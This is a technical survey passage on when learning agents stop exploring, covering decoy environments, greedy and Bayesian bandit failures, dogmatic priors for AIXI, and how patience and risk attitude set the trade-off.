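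An algorithm can check a finite list of tabular environments by first computing the best policy for each one. For each ordered pair of environments, it treats the first as the truth and the second as the rival, then follows the rival's best policy through all the states it can reach. The rival is a decoy if the two environments agree on the rewards and transition probabilities at every step and the policy is suboptimal in the truth. With n environments, this requires solving n planning problems and making at most n(n − 1) comparisons.

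In the five-state environment, this check confirms that P^B is a decoy for P^G. P^G is not a decoy for P^B, because the best policy under P^G begins by probing, which has a different result under P^B. The agent can therefore be trapped only under the good kernel, P^G.

Theorem 10 does not apply to the five-state environment as it stands. The theorem assumes that the probabilities two models give to the same outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor B, which rules out outcomes that are possible under one model and impossible under another. A probe in this environment has such outcomes. The theorem also gives the algorithm warm-up data on every policy, and a single warm-up probe would reveal the kernel. The algorithm's failures come from unlucky samples, whereas the agent that Song and colleagues describe gets stuck because of its prior and caution, before it has sampled the probe. An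 episodic version of the environment would meet the assumption if probing and committing sometimes led to the wrong state, and P^B would still be a decoy.

A table of counts makes decoys easy to construct. Its rows are independent, so a decoy can copy the true environment on every row the agent's policy uses and send all other actions to the worst state. The policy is then optimal in the decoy, unless an unused action's immediate reward is high enough to make it worth taking anyway. None of the theorems covers this case exactly, since Theorem 10 needs a finite list of models and the extension to infinite lists is only for bandits. But the construction is a good reason to assume that an agent with such a table can get trapped, unless its rule makes it explore.

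### Which kinds of problem have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues examine several common structures that let an agent draw inferences from one action to another. After rounding the possible values to a finite grid, they find decoys for almost all instances, even though such inferences might seem to reduce the need for exploration.

In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector of features, and its mean reward is the dot product of that vector and an unknown parameter vector. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 and the true parameters are (0.6, 0.2). The best arm is (1, 1), with a mean of 0.8, while arm (1, −1) has a mean of 0.4. If the parameters were (0.2, −0.2), arm (1, −1) would still have a mean of 0.4 but would be the best arm. An agent that always takes this arm learns the difference between the two parameters but nothing about their sum. The general proof uses the same construction, reversing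 the sign of the smallest parameter.

In a Lipschitz bandit, the mean rewards of two arms can differ by at most the distance between them, so almost any suboptimal arm with a positive reward can be a decoy arm. The decoy function assigns this arm its true reward and assigns the other arms rewards that decrease with distance from it, down to zero.

Polynomial bandits also have decoys for almost all instances, but the loss from a decoy may be very small. Suppose the mean reward of action a is 0.8 − (a − 0.5)², and the agent knows the curvature but not the position of the peak. The proof for quadratic curves gets a decoy by moving the peak one grid step. With steps of 0.1, this gives a decoy with its peak at 0.4 and a height of 0.79, so an agent stuck there loses 0.01 per round. A curve with its peak at 0.2 and a height of 0.71 is also a decoy, and an agent stuck there loses 0.09 per round.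 A list of decoys is therefore more useful if it includes the loss from each.

For infinite lists of reward functions, Slivkins and colleagues give a partial result that uses a margin ε. The greedy algorithm succeeds if knowing a suboptimal arm's mean to within ε is enough to rule that arm out. It fails with positive probability if the list contains a decoy and every function within ε of it. In the second case, the best-fitting function may keep changing forever while the chosen arm stays the same.

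Varied contexts can keep the greedy algorithm out of a trap. A context is information that arrives before each choice, such as a customer's profile. In a linear contextual bandit, it determines each arm's features. Suppose each arm's features vary independently of the other arms', and the possible feature vectors of every arm span all the dimensions of the parameter vector. Any fixed policy then encounters enough different feature vectors to determine all the parameters, so there is no decoy. Very small variations are enough, although the speed of learning depends on their size. According to Slivkins and colleagues, earlier work with random variation of size σ in the features bounds the greedy algorithm's regret at roughly √T/σ.

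Varying contexts do not prevent the trap if some parameter affects only one arm. The agent may wrongly believe that this parameter is very negative, avoid the arm in every context, and never see data that would correct the belief. Contexts also do not help in Lipschitz problems, where an observation gives little information about distant arms. In its literature review, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) likewise describes failure with positive probability as typical for ordinary bandits, and describes linear contextual bandits as the main setting where greedy algorithms do well.

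Adding contexts can also create a trap. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) studies a setting where each arm must bring in a minimum revenue. With a single context, this forces the greedy algorithm to keep playing every arm, so it keeps learning about all of them and has sublinear regret. With two contexts, it can meet the minimums without learning enough. For example, suppose arm 1 earns 1 in the first context and 2 in the second, arm 2 earns the reverse, and each must earn at least 0.1. Playing each arm in its better context earns 4 in total. The opposite pairing earns only 2 but also meets both minimums, and the greedy algorithm settles on it with constant probability.

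### A trap without a decoy

The theorems of Slivkins and colleagues concern an algorithm that picks one best-fitting model. A Bayesian agent that averages over models can behave differently, as in the example of the seller with two possible demand curves. A seller who always picked the better-fitting curve would charge either 0.78 or 1.33, never the uninformative price of 1. The curves predict a sale with probability 0.70 and 0.57 at a price of 0.78, and with probability 0.20 and 0.40 at 1.33, so sales at either price soon show which curve is correct. Neither hypothesis is a decoy for the other, and Theorem 3 guarantees this seller sublinear regret on a finite grid of prices.

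The myopic Bayesian seller instead averages over both curves, so it charges 1 when its belief in hypothesis 1 is q = 2/3. This price is wrong under the seller's own model, so the policy is not information-aware. Harrison and colleagues nevertheless describe variants of it as common in practice.

A Bayesian agent can therefore get trapped without a decoy. A decoy also doesn't guarantee a trap. In the five-state environment, P^B is a decoy for P^G, but both risk-neutral planners still probe at μ = 0.9. For an agent that averages or takes quantiles, the check also requires finding the policies on which the environments under consideration agree, and testing whether the agent's rule selects any of them at a belief the agent can reach.

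The seller can get stuck even if its belief doesn't start at 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both curves are linear, the belief can never jump across that point. As it approaches 2/3, the myopic price approaches 1 and each sale or refusal carries less information. At q = 0.6, for example, the seller charges about 0.96, and the probability of a sale at that price is 0.533 under one curve and 0.511 under the other. A refusal raises q to only 0.611, and a sale lowers it to 0.590.

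This barrier makes it possible to calculate the probability of getting stuck. Suppose the seller starts with a belief q₀ below 2/3. If hypothesis 1 is true, the belief would have to cross 2/3 to reach the truth, so it converges to 2/3 with certainty. If hypothesis 0 is true, it converges either to 0 or to 2/3. A Bayesian's current belief always equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. If x is the probability of getting stuck under hypothesis 0, then

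q₀ = q₀ · (2/3) + (1 − q₀) · (2/3) · x, which gives x = q₀ / [2(1 − q₀)].

A seller who starts at 0.5 gets stuck half the time under hypothesis 0 and always under hypothesis 1, or 75% of the time overall. A seller who starts at 0.2 gets stuck 12.5% of the time under hypothesis 0, but still always under hypothesis 1.

Harrison and colleagues simulated the seller who starts at 0.5, with each hypothesis true in half of the runs. They measured losses in units of the revenue a fully informed seller would expect from one customer. The average loss was 14.5 units after 250 customers and 27.4 after 500, an increase of about 0.052 per customer. The probabilities of getting stuck given above imply the same rate.

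An uninformative price is harmless if the seller never charges it. In another example from Harrison and colleagues, the two demand curves are S-shaped and cross at the uninformative price of 0.95. For beliefs near 0.54, expected revenue has one peak at a low price and another at a high price. As the belief passes 0.54, the high-price peak becomes the higher of the two, and the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller never charges 0.95, every price it does charge is informative, and its belief converges to the truth exponentially fast. The total loss stays bounded, at around 4 units in the simulation.

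### Estimates that settle at an uninformative point

Certainty-equivalence control, which acts on a single estimate as though it were exact, can fail in the same gradual way. In the main example of Keskin and Zeevi, the agent sets a control x and observes θx plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, where the true value of θ is 2.5. It estimates θ by least squares and sets the next control to the estimate minus 1. If the estimate is 1, the control is 0, so the observation is pure noise and the estimate does not change. In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, about 20% of the estimates converged to 1, and they stayed there when the runs were extended to 30,000 periods.

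With continuous noise, the estimate almost never equals 1 exactly, so each control still gives a little information, in proportion to x². Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if the sum of x² over all periods is infinite, and to 1 if the sum is finite. An estimate near 1 leads to a small control, which gives little information and so leaves the estimate near 1. Condition 2 is therefore stricter than necessary. Outcomes may differ slightly across environments, as long as the differences shrink fast enough to keep the total information finite.

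The corresponding check is whether the permitted range of estimates includes a value whose control is uninformative. If so, incomplete learning has positive probability. This also holds for a class of nonlinear responses, and in one nonlinear example, 30% of runs got stuck. Otherwise, if the range includes no such value, the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1.

A changing environment might seem likely to shake the estimate loose, but it depends on the direction of the change. Keskin and Zeevi tried several patterns:

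| How the true θ behaves | Result over 10,000 periods |
|---|---|
| Constant at 2.5 | About 20% of estimates settle at 1 |
| Cycles slowly between 2.5 and 4.5 | About 20% settle at 1 |
| Follows a random walk | About 45% settle at 1 |
| Rises steadily away from 1, roughly as the square root of log t | More than 96% follow the true value |

The random walk does worst because it keeps returning to values near 1, where controls are uninformative. A steady drift away from 1 helps because the signal θx grows while the noise stays the same size.

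Limited memory works even when θ is constant. Keskin and Zeevi divide time into windows, hold the control x constant within each one, and then estimate θ from that window's data alone. The length of a window is inversely proportional to x² and also grows logarithmically with time. If the control is close to zero, the window is long enough to make up for the weak signal, and old data cannot hold the new estimate near 1. In the example with constant θ, more than 95% of the runs ended within 5% of the true value.

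The guarantee applies to the long run, and escape can be slow. With the simulations' settings, a control of 0.1 would require a window of over 300,000 periods, and a control of 0.01 would require about 44 million.

### How likely failure is for greedy and nearly greedy agents

Most of these theorems show that failure has positive probability but don't give its size. Banihashem and colleagues give more precise figures for two unrelated arms and relate them to how far the agent's estimates depart from the average observed rewards. An arm with an average reward of m over n pulls has a confidence interval of m ± √(η/n), where η sets the width. An agent is η-confident if it assigns each arm a value in that arm's interval and pulls the arm with the higher value. The definition covers optimists, which use the top of the interval, pessimists, which use the bottom, and agents that pick a point at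 random.

If η stays constant, every such agent can fail. Given enough initial samples and a small enough difference between the arms, the probability that the agent never takes the better arm again is at least about e^(−O(η)) divided by the square root of the number of initial samples. The proof combines two events: the better arm's initial samples have an unusually low average, and the worse arm's running average never falls below a somewhat higher threshold. If the gap between that low average and the threshold is too wide for the confidence intervals to cover, the agent never tries the better arm again.

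Optimists have regret of at most order T · e^(−Ω(η)), plus a term that does not grow with T, so the exponential dependence on η is the best possible for them. This explains why the standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm widens its intervals with the horizon. When η is a large enough multiple of log T, the factor e^(−Ω(η)) cancels T, and regret is only logarithmic. Banihashem and colleagues obtain a similar bound even when only a small random fraction of the decisions are optimistic.

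For the plain greedy algorithm, η is 0. If each arm has N₀ initial samples and the arms differ by less than about 1/√N₀, the probability of failure is at least of order 1/√N₀. The simplest argument for failure, in which every initial sample of the better arm is a 0, gives a far smaller lower bound. With 100 samples and a success rate of 0.5, this would happen less than once in 10³⁰ runs, whereas 1/√100 is a tenth. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, but collecting more initial data reduces the risk of failure much more slowly than it reduces the chance of drawing all 0s.

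The extension to Bayesian agents assumes that their beliefs about the two arms are independent Beta distributions, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet. An agent that values each arm at its posterior mean is η-confident for some constant η, and so is one that uses a fixed quantile ζ or 1 − ζ. For the quantile agents, η grows with ln(1/ζ), so the lower bound on the failure probability shrinks only like a power of ζ. This bound applies to both the fixed lower-tail rule and the optimistic rule that uses the upper quantile, so an agent that always values arms at their 0.99-quantile can still abandon the better arm for good.

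Banihashem and colleagues also have a result for a Bayesian agent that maximizes the posterior mean. It holds for any prior, including one in which the arms are related. If the prior mean of arm 1 exceeds that of arm 2 by Δ, the probability that the agent never tries arm 2, averaged over the prior, is at least Δ. With prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, that probability is at least 10%.

The proof again uses the fact that current expectations equal the average of future ones. The expected difference between the arms must therefore still average Δ when the agent first tries arm 2 or, if it never does, at the end of the run. In runs where the agent tries arm 2, the expected difference is zero or negative at that moment. In the other runs it is at most 1, so the runs where the agent never tries arm 2 must have a total probability of at least Δ.

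Never trying arm 2 is a mistake only if arm 2 is better. Banihashem and colleagues show that expected regret is linear if the prior spreads some probability over every combination of mean rewards, but their lower bound on the loss per round can be very small. Suppose the mean of arm 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and the mean of arm 2 anywhere between 0 and 1, independently. Their bound for independent arms guarantees an average loss of at least about 0.00002 per round, or 20 units of reward in a million rounds. The actual loss may be much larger, and simulating a particular agent and prior will give a better estimate.

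## Deciding whether stopping exploration is a mistake

Greedy agents and fixed-belief planners give information no value, so they sometimes stop collecting it. A Bayes-adaptive agent fully accounts for the value of information, yet it too can settle on one action forever and never try a better one. An observer who knows the true environment will see that the choice is bad, but no other plan had a higher expected reward given the agent's prior and goal.

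### Why an optimal agent stops

In the earlier example with two arms, one arm gives a known reward of 0.3. The other gives 1 with an unknown probability θ, for which the agent starts with a uniform prior. A greedy agent abandons the unknown arm if the first two tries fail. A risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive agent with γ = 0.9 tries a third time. The posterior mean of θ is then 0.25, so another try gives 0.05 less reward on average than the known arm. But the try succeeds with probability 0.25, and a success would raise the mean to 0.4. Taking the unknown arm from then on would be worth 4, compared with 3 for the known arm. That gain of 1 is worth 0.225 now, after weighting by its probability and discounting by one step.

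After five failures in a row, the posterior mean of θ is 1/7, and trying the unknown arm again would lower the expected immediate reward by about 0.157. For an upper bound on the possible gain, suppose the next try revealed θ exactly. The agent would then switch permanently to the unknown arm if θ were above 0.3. It gives this only a 12% chance, and the expected gain over all values of θ is 0.106. This is less than the 0.157 loss, and a real try reveals much less about θ, so the agent takes the known arm. Pulling the known arm gives no information about θ, so the agent never goes back to the unknown one.

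If θ is 0.9, the agent gets stuck like this with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. The greedy agent's risk was about 1%, so valuing information makes the mistake much rarer but doesn't rule it out. With γ = 0.99, the same ceiling shows that the agent gives up after at most nine straight failures. At any discount factor below 1, some number of straight failures is enough to make the agent give up.

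*Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for a safe arm and a risky arm in continuous time. The optimal policy is a stopping rule that uses the risky arm until its value falls to that of the safe arm. Under the paper's conditions, the agent can learn the risky arm's type only in the limit, by using that arm for an unlimited time, so it is still uncertain of the type when it stops.

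An agent can plan well and still have that doubt. Take the five-state environment of Song and colleagues with γ = 0.9, a safe reward of 0.5 and a 10% chance that the good kernel is true. If 1,000 agents each faced an environment drawn from this prior, about 100 would face the good kernel and gain 3.1 each by probing, while the other 900 would lose 0.5 each. If all of them probed, they would gain 310 and lose 450, for a net loss of 140. Staying is therefore the better choice under this prior, even though it leaves the agent with a 10% chance of being wrong forever.

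### What economists proved about optimal sellers

Rothschild's seller chooses from a short list of prices and discounts future revenue, and may never find the best price even with an optimal policy. Two shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices, even though both experimented optimally. The mechanism is the same as in the two-arm example. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) point out that when actions are discrete, a single experiment may have a minimum cost. An optimal policy stops experimenting once the expected value of information drops below that cost.

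A seller who can charge any price has no such minimum, since a price very close to the current one costs almost nothing to try. This seller can still stop experimenting, because such a small price change may reveal almost nothing. McLennan (1984) shows this in a model with two possible demand curves that cross at one price.

The seller from Harrison and colleagues' example shows how the two effects compare. At a belief of q = 2/3 the seller charges the uninformative price of 1 and expects revenue of 0.5 per customer. Charging one customer 1.1 instead lowers expected revenue by 0.005. It also moves the belief to about 0.70 after a sale or 0.64 after a refusal, and adjusting the price to the new belief raises expected revenue by an average of 0.00013 for each later customer. If the seller runs no further experiments, this pays only if γ/(1 − γ) is above about 38, which requires γ above 0.97.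 Halving the size of the experiment cuts both the cost and the gain to about a quarter, so a smaller experiment is no better a bargain. (These figures are worked out from the two demand curves. A seller who planned a series of experiments would find them worthwhile at a somewhat lower γ.)

Loertscher and McLennan generalize this case. They call a belief critical if the policy's action at that belief is uninformative. McLennan had shown that for discount factors in some range above zero, the optimal policy is close enough to the myopic one that the belief can never cross the critical point. The 2020 paper does not need this barrier and allows any finite number of possible environments. It gives conditions under which an optimal but impatient agent's belief converges to a critical belief with positive probability.

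Suppose each observation either halves the distance between the agent's belief and the critical belief or increases it by half, with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, as Bayes' rule requires. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so over a long run the belief almost certainly closes in. Loertscher and McLennan give a general condition based on the expected logarithm of the ratio of new distance to old. If this expected logarithm is negative in every direction around the critical belief, an agent that starts nearby is likely to converge to that belief. If it is positive in every direction, the agent never converges to the critical belief from any other belief. With two environments, the belief can only move along a line. With three or more, it can also move sideways, which increases the distance and works against convergence.

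Loertscher and McLennan conclude that this kind of stop is to be expected mainly when outcomes are binary. With two environments and two outcomes, such as a sale or a refusal, an uninformative price has to satisfy only one equation, so one may well exist. With three outcomes it has to satisfy two equations at once, which is less likely. They mention one important exception, which arises when everyone has used the same action for a long time, perhaps because the law required it. The only environments still plausible are then those in which that action has about the same outcome probabilities, so it has become nearly uninformative. An agent that begins with the logs of one long-standing policy is in much the same position.

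In Easley and Kiefer's general control problem, which has an infinite horizon and discounting, complete learning is optimal in some cases and not in others. When the problem has a single state, a risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive agent can stop learning only at beliefs where a greedy agent might also stop. An agent that has stopped learning at some belief will repeat its current action forever. It could instead repeat any other action forever, ignoring the results, and earn that action's expected reward at every step. The current action can therefore be optimal only if its own expected reward is at least as high as that of every other action, which makes it a greedy choice. If every greedy choice is informative at every uncertain belief, the optimal agent never stops learning while it is uncertain, although its belief could still approach a point where its actions stop being informative.

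*Optimal Learning by Experimentation* (Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien, 1991) asks when an agent eventually obtains the highest possible payoff, which doesn't require knowing everything about its environment. The paper studies payoffs with and without noise, and finds that the answer depends on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. When the function is smooth and there is no noise, a tiny change of action reveals the slope while barely changing the payoff, so the agent has no reason to settle on an action that a small change would improve. It may still settle at a local maximum, because the slope there doesn't show whether the payoff is higher elsewhere. If the payoff jumps at some point, even trying nearby actions may not reveal the jump.

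### How patience changes the answer

In the five-state environment, the effect of the discount factor fits in one formula. A failed probe costs one safe reward, c. A successful one gains (γ² − c)/(1 − γ), the difference between committing and staying. A risk-neutral Bayes-adaptive agent weighs these by their probabilities and probes only if

μ > c(1 − γ) / [γ(γ − c)].

With c = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.42 at γ = 0.8, 0.14 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For patient agents, it is close to 1 − γ. An agent with γ = 0.99, which looks about 100 steps ahead, will therefore probe if it puts the chance of success at 2%, but not if it puts it at 0.1%.

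A fixed number of steps without discounting gives nearly the same result. Over T steps, a successful probe gains 0.5T − 2 and a failed one still loses 0.5. The agent should probe if μ is above about 0.143 when T = 10 and above about 0.010 when T = 100.

The threshold disappears if the agent cares only about its average reward over an infinite future. Staying then earns 0.5 per step, and probing earns 1 with probability μ and 0.5 otherwise. The single reward lost by probing has no effect on the average, so any positive μ justifies probing. The drawback is that no finite delay affects the average either, so an agent that waits a million steps before it probes does exactly as well by this standard as one that probes at once.

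In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Jacko (2019) traces the disagreement over complete learning to these different objectives. He distinguishes three schools of bandit research. The school that began with Robbins maximizes the long-run average reward and puts finding the better arm ahead of any reward lost in the search. The schools of Berry and Gittins balance learning against earning, and the balance depends on the horizon or the discount factor. A policy that stops exploring is therefore a failure by the first school's standard but may be optimal by the standards of the other two. Much of the regret theory in the previous section follows the first school, since it counts any permanent loss as a failure, however unlikely that loss seemed at the start.

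In other problems, a sufficiently patient agent should never stop exploring. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) constructs one that resembles guessing the digits of π, where there is always another digit to find. At each step the agent either uses the digits it already knows or gives up immediate reward to try the next one. The paper proves that no policy that stops exploring is optimal under a criterion that compares policies as patience grows without limit.

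Patience helps less if a failed experiment is permanent, because a patient agent gives more weight to the possible loss as well as the possible gain. In Song and colleagues' other example, a risky action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or −L forever. A risk-neutral agent takes the risk if μ > (c/γ + L)/(1 + L). With c = 0.5 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.78 at γ = 0.9 and 0.75 at γ = 0.99, and it never drops below 0.75.

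In the economic models, patience makes a wrong stop rarer but never impossible when the choice is among separate arms, while it can remove the stopping point when prices are continuous. Loertscher and McLennan note that when γ is close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake. In McLennan's example, the optimal price then jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other as the belief changes. The belief can settle only at the truth because every price the seller charges is informative.

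Raising γ can make an agent resume exploring, but whether this is a legitimate fix depends on how γ was chosen. If γ reflects a real preference, or a real chance that the task will end, raising it gives the agent a different goal. But programmers often choose γ only to make the computation stable or fast, and an agent that stops exploring because of such a setting may be planning well for a goal that nobody wants it to pursue.

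### A prior that can enforce almost any policy

No matter how patient an agent is, it can stop exploring if its prior gives the good environment a low enough probability. A natural remedy is a prior that rules nothing out. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies this idea to all computable environments, meaning every environment that some program could simulate. It plans Bayes-adaptively with a prior that gives each of these environments a positive probability, and a higher one to those with shorter programs. No real computer can run AIXI, but researchers have used it as a standard for what an ideal learning agent would do.

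By one standard, an agent eventually acts well if the average gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI fails this standard. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. If AIXI has stopped trying some action by step 10,000, there is another computable environment that is identical until then but rewards that action generously afterwards. In this second environment, AIXI sees the same history, so it makes the same choices and never finds the reward. It always gives the second environment a positive probability, but one too low to justify trying the action. Orseau's result covers any Bayesian agent of this kind with a fixed prior.

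Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad this can get. They prove that for any computable policy π, however foolish, some prior over all computable environments makes AIXI follow π for as long as its expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold ε. They call this a dogmatic prior. They measure value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the construction has five steps:

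1. Start with an ordinary universal prior and call its weighted average of all environments ξ.
2. Define a new environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the agent's first departure from π, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Mix the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.
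4. Let the agent follow π. Both parts of the mixture gave its observations the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1 to ε. The agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long it lives.
5. Compare its options. Following π is worth what ξ predicts, which is more than ε by assumption. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

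With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that deviating from the policy π leads to hell. It will therefore keep following π for a reward of 0.02, even if a reward of 0.9 is one action away. It deviates only when it expects almost no reward from π, because it then has little to lose.

The dogmatic prior supplies a decoy, in the previous section's sense, for every possible environment. Each decoy matches its original while the agent follows π and penalizes any departure from π. The agent can still learn which original fits its observations, and AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. But each decoy keeps outweighing its original by the same ratio, and only a departure from π could change that. As with the table of counts, the fact that the agent's beliefs keep improving is not evidence that it has avoided a trap.

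Leike and Hutter also apply the theorem to simpler tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent pulling any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep the agent in any loop that provides some reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep the agent following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. The result applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning in general if the designer can freely reweight the prior.

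There are two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward predicts bits successfully, because no threat about the future can deter it. In the second exception, the environments are ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no mistake is permanent, and the agent's effective horizon grows without bound, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. This happens, for example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/t² instead of γ^t. The Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the true optimum, because no environment in this class contains a permanent hell and any temporary loss eventually becomes small compared with the future the agent cares about.

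### Whether the prior or the agent is at fault

One reply to the theorem is that the agent has done nothing wrong. Anyone with a tolerable alternative would also avoid an action they were 99% sure led to permanent misery. The 99% is absurd, but it comes from whoever wrote the prior. On this view, the theorem shows only that an agent with a bad prior makes bad decisions, and the remedy is a better prior.

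The reply is correct about the agent's reasoning, but it gives up one attraction of universal priors, that the choice among them matters little in the long run. This holds for an agent that only predicts, because the data arrive whatever it believes and eventually outweigh the prior. An agent that acts chooses which data it gets, so its prior can lead it to avoid the data that would correct that prior. Giving every environment positive probability is therefore no longer enough to ensure that the data eventually outweigh the prior.

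It is also hard to say in general what a better prior would be. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and the dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd choice of language. Leike and Hutter calculate that requiring the language to have short translators to and from some standard language would not exclude much. Running a program from the standard language in the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the translator has to contain little more than a description of π, ε and the standard language, so a simple bad policy needs only a short translator. The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

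Leike and Hutter blame the combination of prior and discounting. A discounting agent has to start collecting reward early, when it knows little and relies on its prior. If it then explores too little, the prior's biases remain. This explanation fits the formula for the five-state environment, where a change in either μ or γ can reverse the decision.

When people discussed the theorem online, some proposed a separate **learning phase**, in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try things it would have avoided. This would work against the dogmatic prior as constructed, because the environment ν gives probability 0 to any positive reward after a departure from π, so one positive reward after a forced departure refutes ν. But a slightly different prior could use a hell environment that punishes departures only after the first 10,000 steps, and a learning phase of 10,000 steps would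 provide no evidence against it. The phase works only if the prior already treats what happens during training as a good guide to what happens later.

The other proposal is to **add exploration** regardless of how valuable the agent estimates it to be. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy but adds phases of exploration. Its average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever universal prior it starts with. But it must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think are extremely damaging or dangerous.

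A participant in the online debate objected that no fixed amount of exploration can be right for every prior. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the world if one of them were true. The decision to run it has to depend on how probable that theory is. A prior can make an agent bold in one situation and careful in another, while a single exploration rate applies everywhere. The practical defense of added exploration was that it may be easier to find a rate that works reasonably well with most priors than to verify that a given prior leads to enough exploration.

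When an agent's prior covers a limited set of environments, the objection is stronger than the defense, because the agent's builder can inspect the prior. The builder can list the decoys, add up their probabilities and judge whether the total is defensible. Mohammadi's florist is a mild practical case of dogmatism that a builder could spot this way, since 98% of its prior is on a click curve that barely responds to bids. Nobody can make such a list for a prior over all programs or one implicit in a neural network's weights, so there is a better case there for a rule that forces some exploration.

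### A test for a particular stop

To judge whether an agent's rule was wrong to stop exploring, we can compare the agent with a Bayes-adaptive planner that has the same belief and the same goal, including the discount factor or horizon and the attitude to risk. If that planner would keep exploring, the rule is mistaken, because the agent is doing worse by its own standard. If the planner would also stop, better planning won't help, and any remaining objection is to the prior, the discount factor or the attitude to risk.

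In the earlier comparison of four planners in the five-state environment, the risk-neutral fixed-belief planner is wrong to stop exploring at μ = 0.4 but not at μ = 0.1, where the Bayes-adaptive planner also stays. At μ = 0.9 both 0.1-quantile planners stay, so anyone who objects to their stopping is objecting to their caution.

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is usually out of reach, but two bounds often settle the matter for a risk-neutral agent whose belief has stopped changing:

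- **To show that the stop is a mistake**, find any plan that probes and has a higher expected value than staying forever. The plan can be crude, such as trying the action once and then choosing whichever action looks best for good. The optimal plan can only be better.
- **To show that the stop is reasonable**, assume that a single probe would reveal the whole environment. Work out the value of each alternative action on that assumption, including what the probe costs and any damage it does. If none is worth more than staying, no real experiment can be either.

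The two-arm example used both bounds. After two failures, a crude plan was enough to justify another try, but after five, even perfect information was not. Between those points, the bounds may not settle whether to try again, and the builder then needs a better approximation of the optimal plan. The perfect-information bound is also of little use when the agent can make very small experiments. It treats a price of 1.001 as if it revealed the demand curve, when it reveals almost nothing.

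If the stop passes the test, the next step is to change one input at a time until the planner probes. For the risk-neutral agent at μ = 0.1, this happens when μ rises above 0.139 or when γ rises above about 0.922. Someone who thinks the agent should have probed must therefore believe that the good kernel is more likely than the prior implies, or care more about the distant future than γ = 0.9 implies. Evidence from similar environments could settle a disagreement about μ, but more data from the environment will not settle one about γ, because that is a disagreement about what the agent is for.

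## Setting how cautious the agent should be

### What caution buys

In the five-state environment, caution keeps the agent away from a test that can hardly hurt it, but in Song and colleagues' other example, the test can do permanent damage. From s₀, a safe action gives a reward of c and leads back to s₀. A risky action gives no immediate reward. Under the good kernel P^G, it leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and under the bad kernel P^B, to a state that gives a reward of −L at every later step. Only the risky action reveals which kernel is true, but the agent can't use that information because it can never leave the state it has reached.

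Suppose γ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and L = 1, and the agent gives P^G a probability of 0.9.

| | If P^G is true | If P^B is true | Average under the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of taking the risk | 9 | −9 | 7.2 |
| Regret of staying safe | 4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Regret of taking the risk | 0 | 14 | 1.4 |

A risk-neutral planner takes the risky action because its expected value is 7.2, compared with 5 for the safe action. A planner that judges actions by their 0.1-quantile values the risky action at −9 and chooses the safe one. This caution cuts the worst loss from 14 to 4 but raises the expected loss by 2.2, from 1.4 to 3.6.

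Song and colleagues measure this kind of risk by "posterior downside exposure". A policy has (β, Λ)-exposure if the agent assigns a probability of at least β to environments in which the policy's regret from the initial state is at least Λ. Their Proposition 2 covers thresholds Λ above (γ − c)/(1 − γ) and up to (c + γL)/(1 − γ), which here means above 4 and up to 14. At each of these thresholds, the risk-neutral policy has (1 − μ, Λ)-exposure, where μ is the probability of P^G, and the quantile policy has none.

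The proposition requires μ > 1/2 and α ≤ 1 − μ, and the safe reward has to lie between two limits:

γ(1 − L)/2 < c < γ(μ − (1 − μ)L).

Above the upper limit (0.72 here), the risk-neutral planner would stay safe too. Below the lower limit, caution increases even the worst possible loss. For example, with L = 0 and c = 0.3, the risky action loses at most 3 and staying safe can lose 6, but the 0.1-quantile planner still stays safe.

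The result also depends on the threshold Λ. If Λ is 4 or less, staying safe has a 0.9 probability of exposure. The measure therefore favors caution only if the builder can tolerate a likely loss of 4 but not an unlikely loss of 14.

### How bad the test can turn out

The same measure gives the opposite result in the five-state environment, where the cautious agent stays in s₀ even though staying has the larger downside. Staying loses 3.1 if P^G is true, which the agent considers 90% likely, while probing and then choosing correctly loses at most 0.5. At a threshold of 1, staying therefore has a 0.9 probability of exposure, and probing has none.

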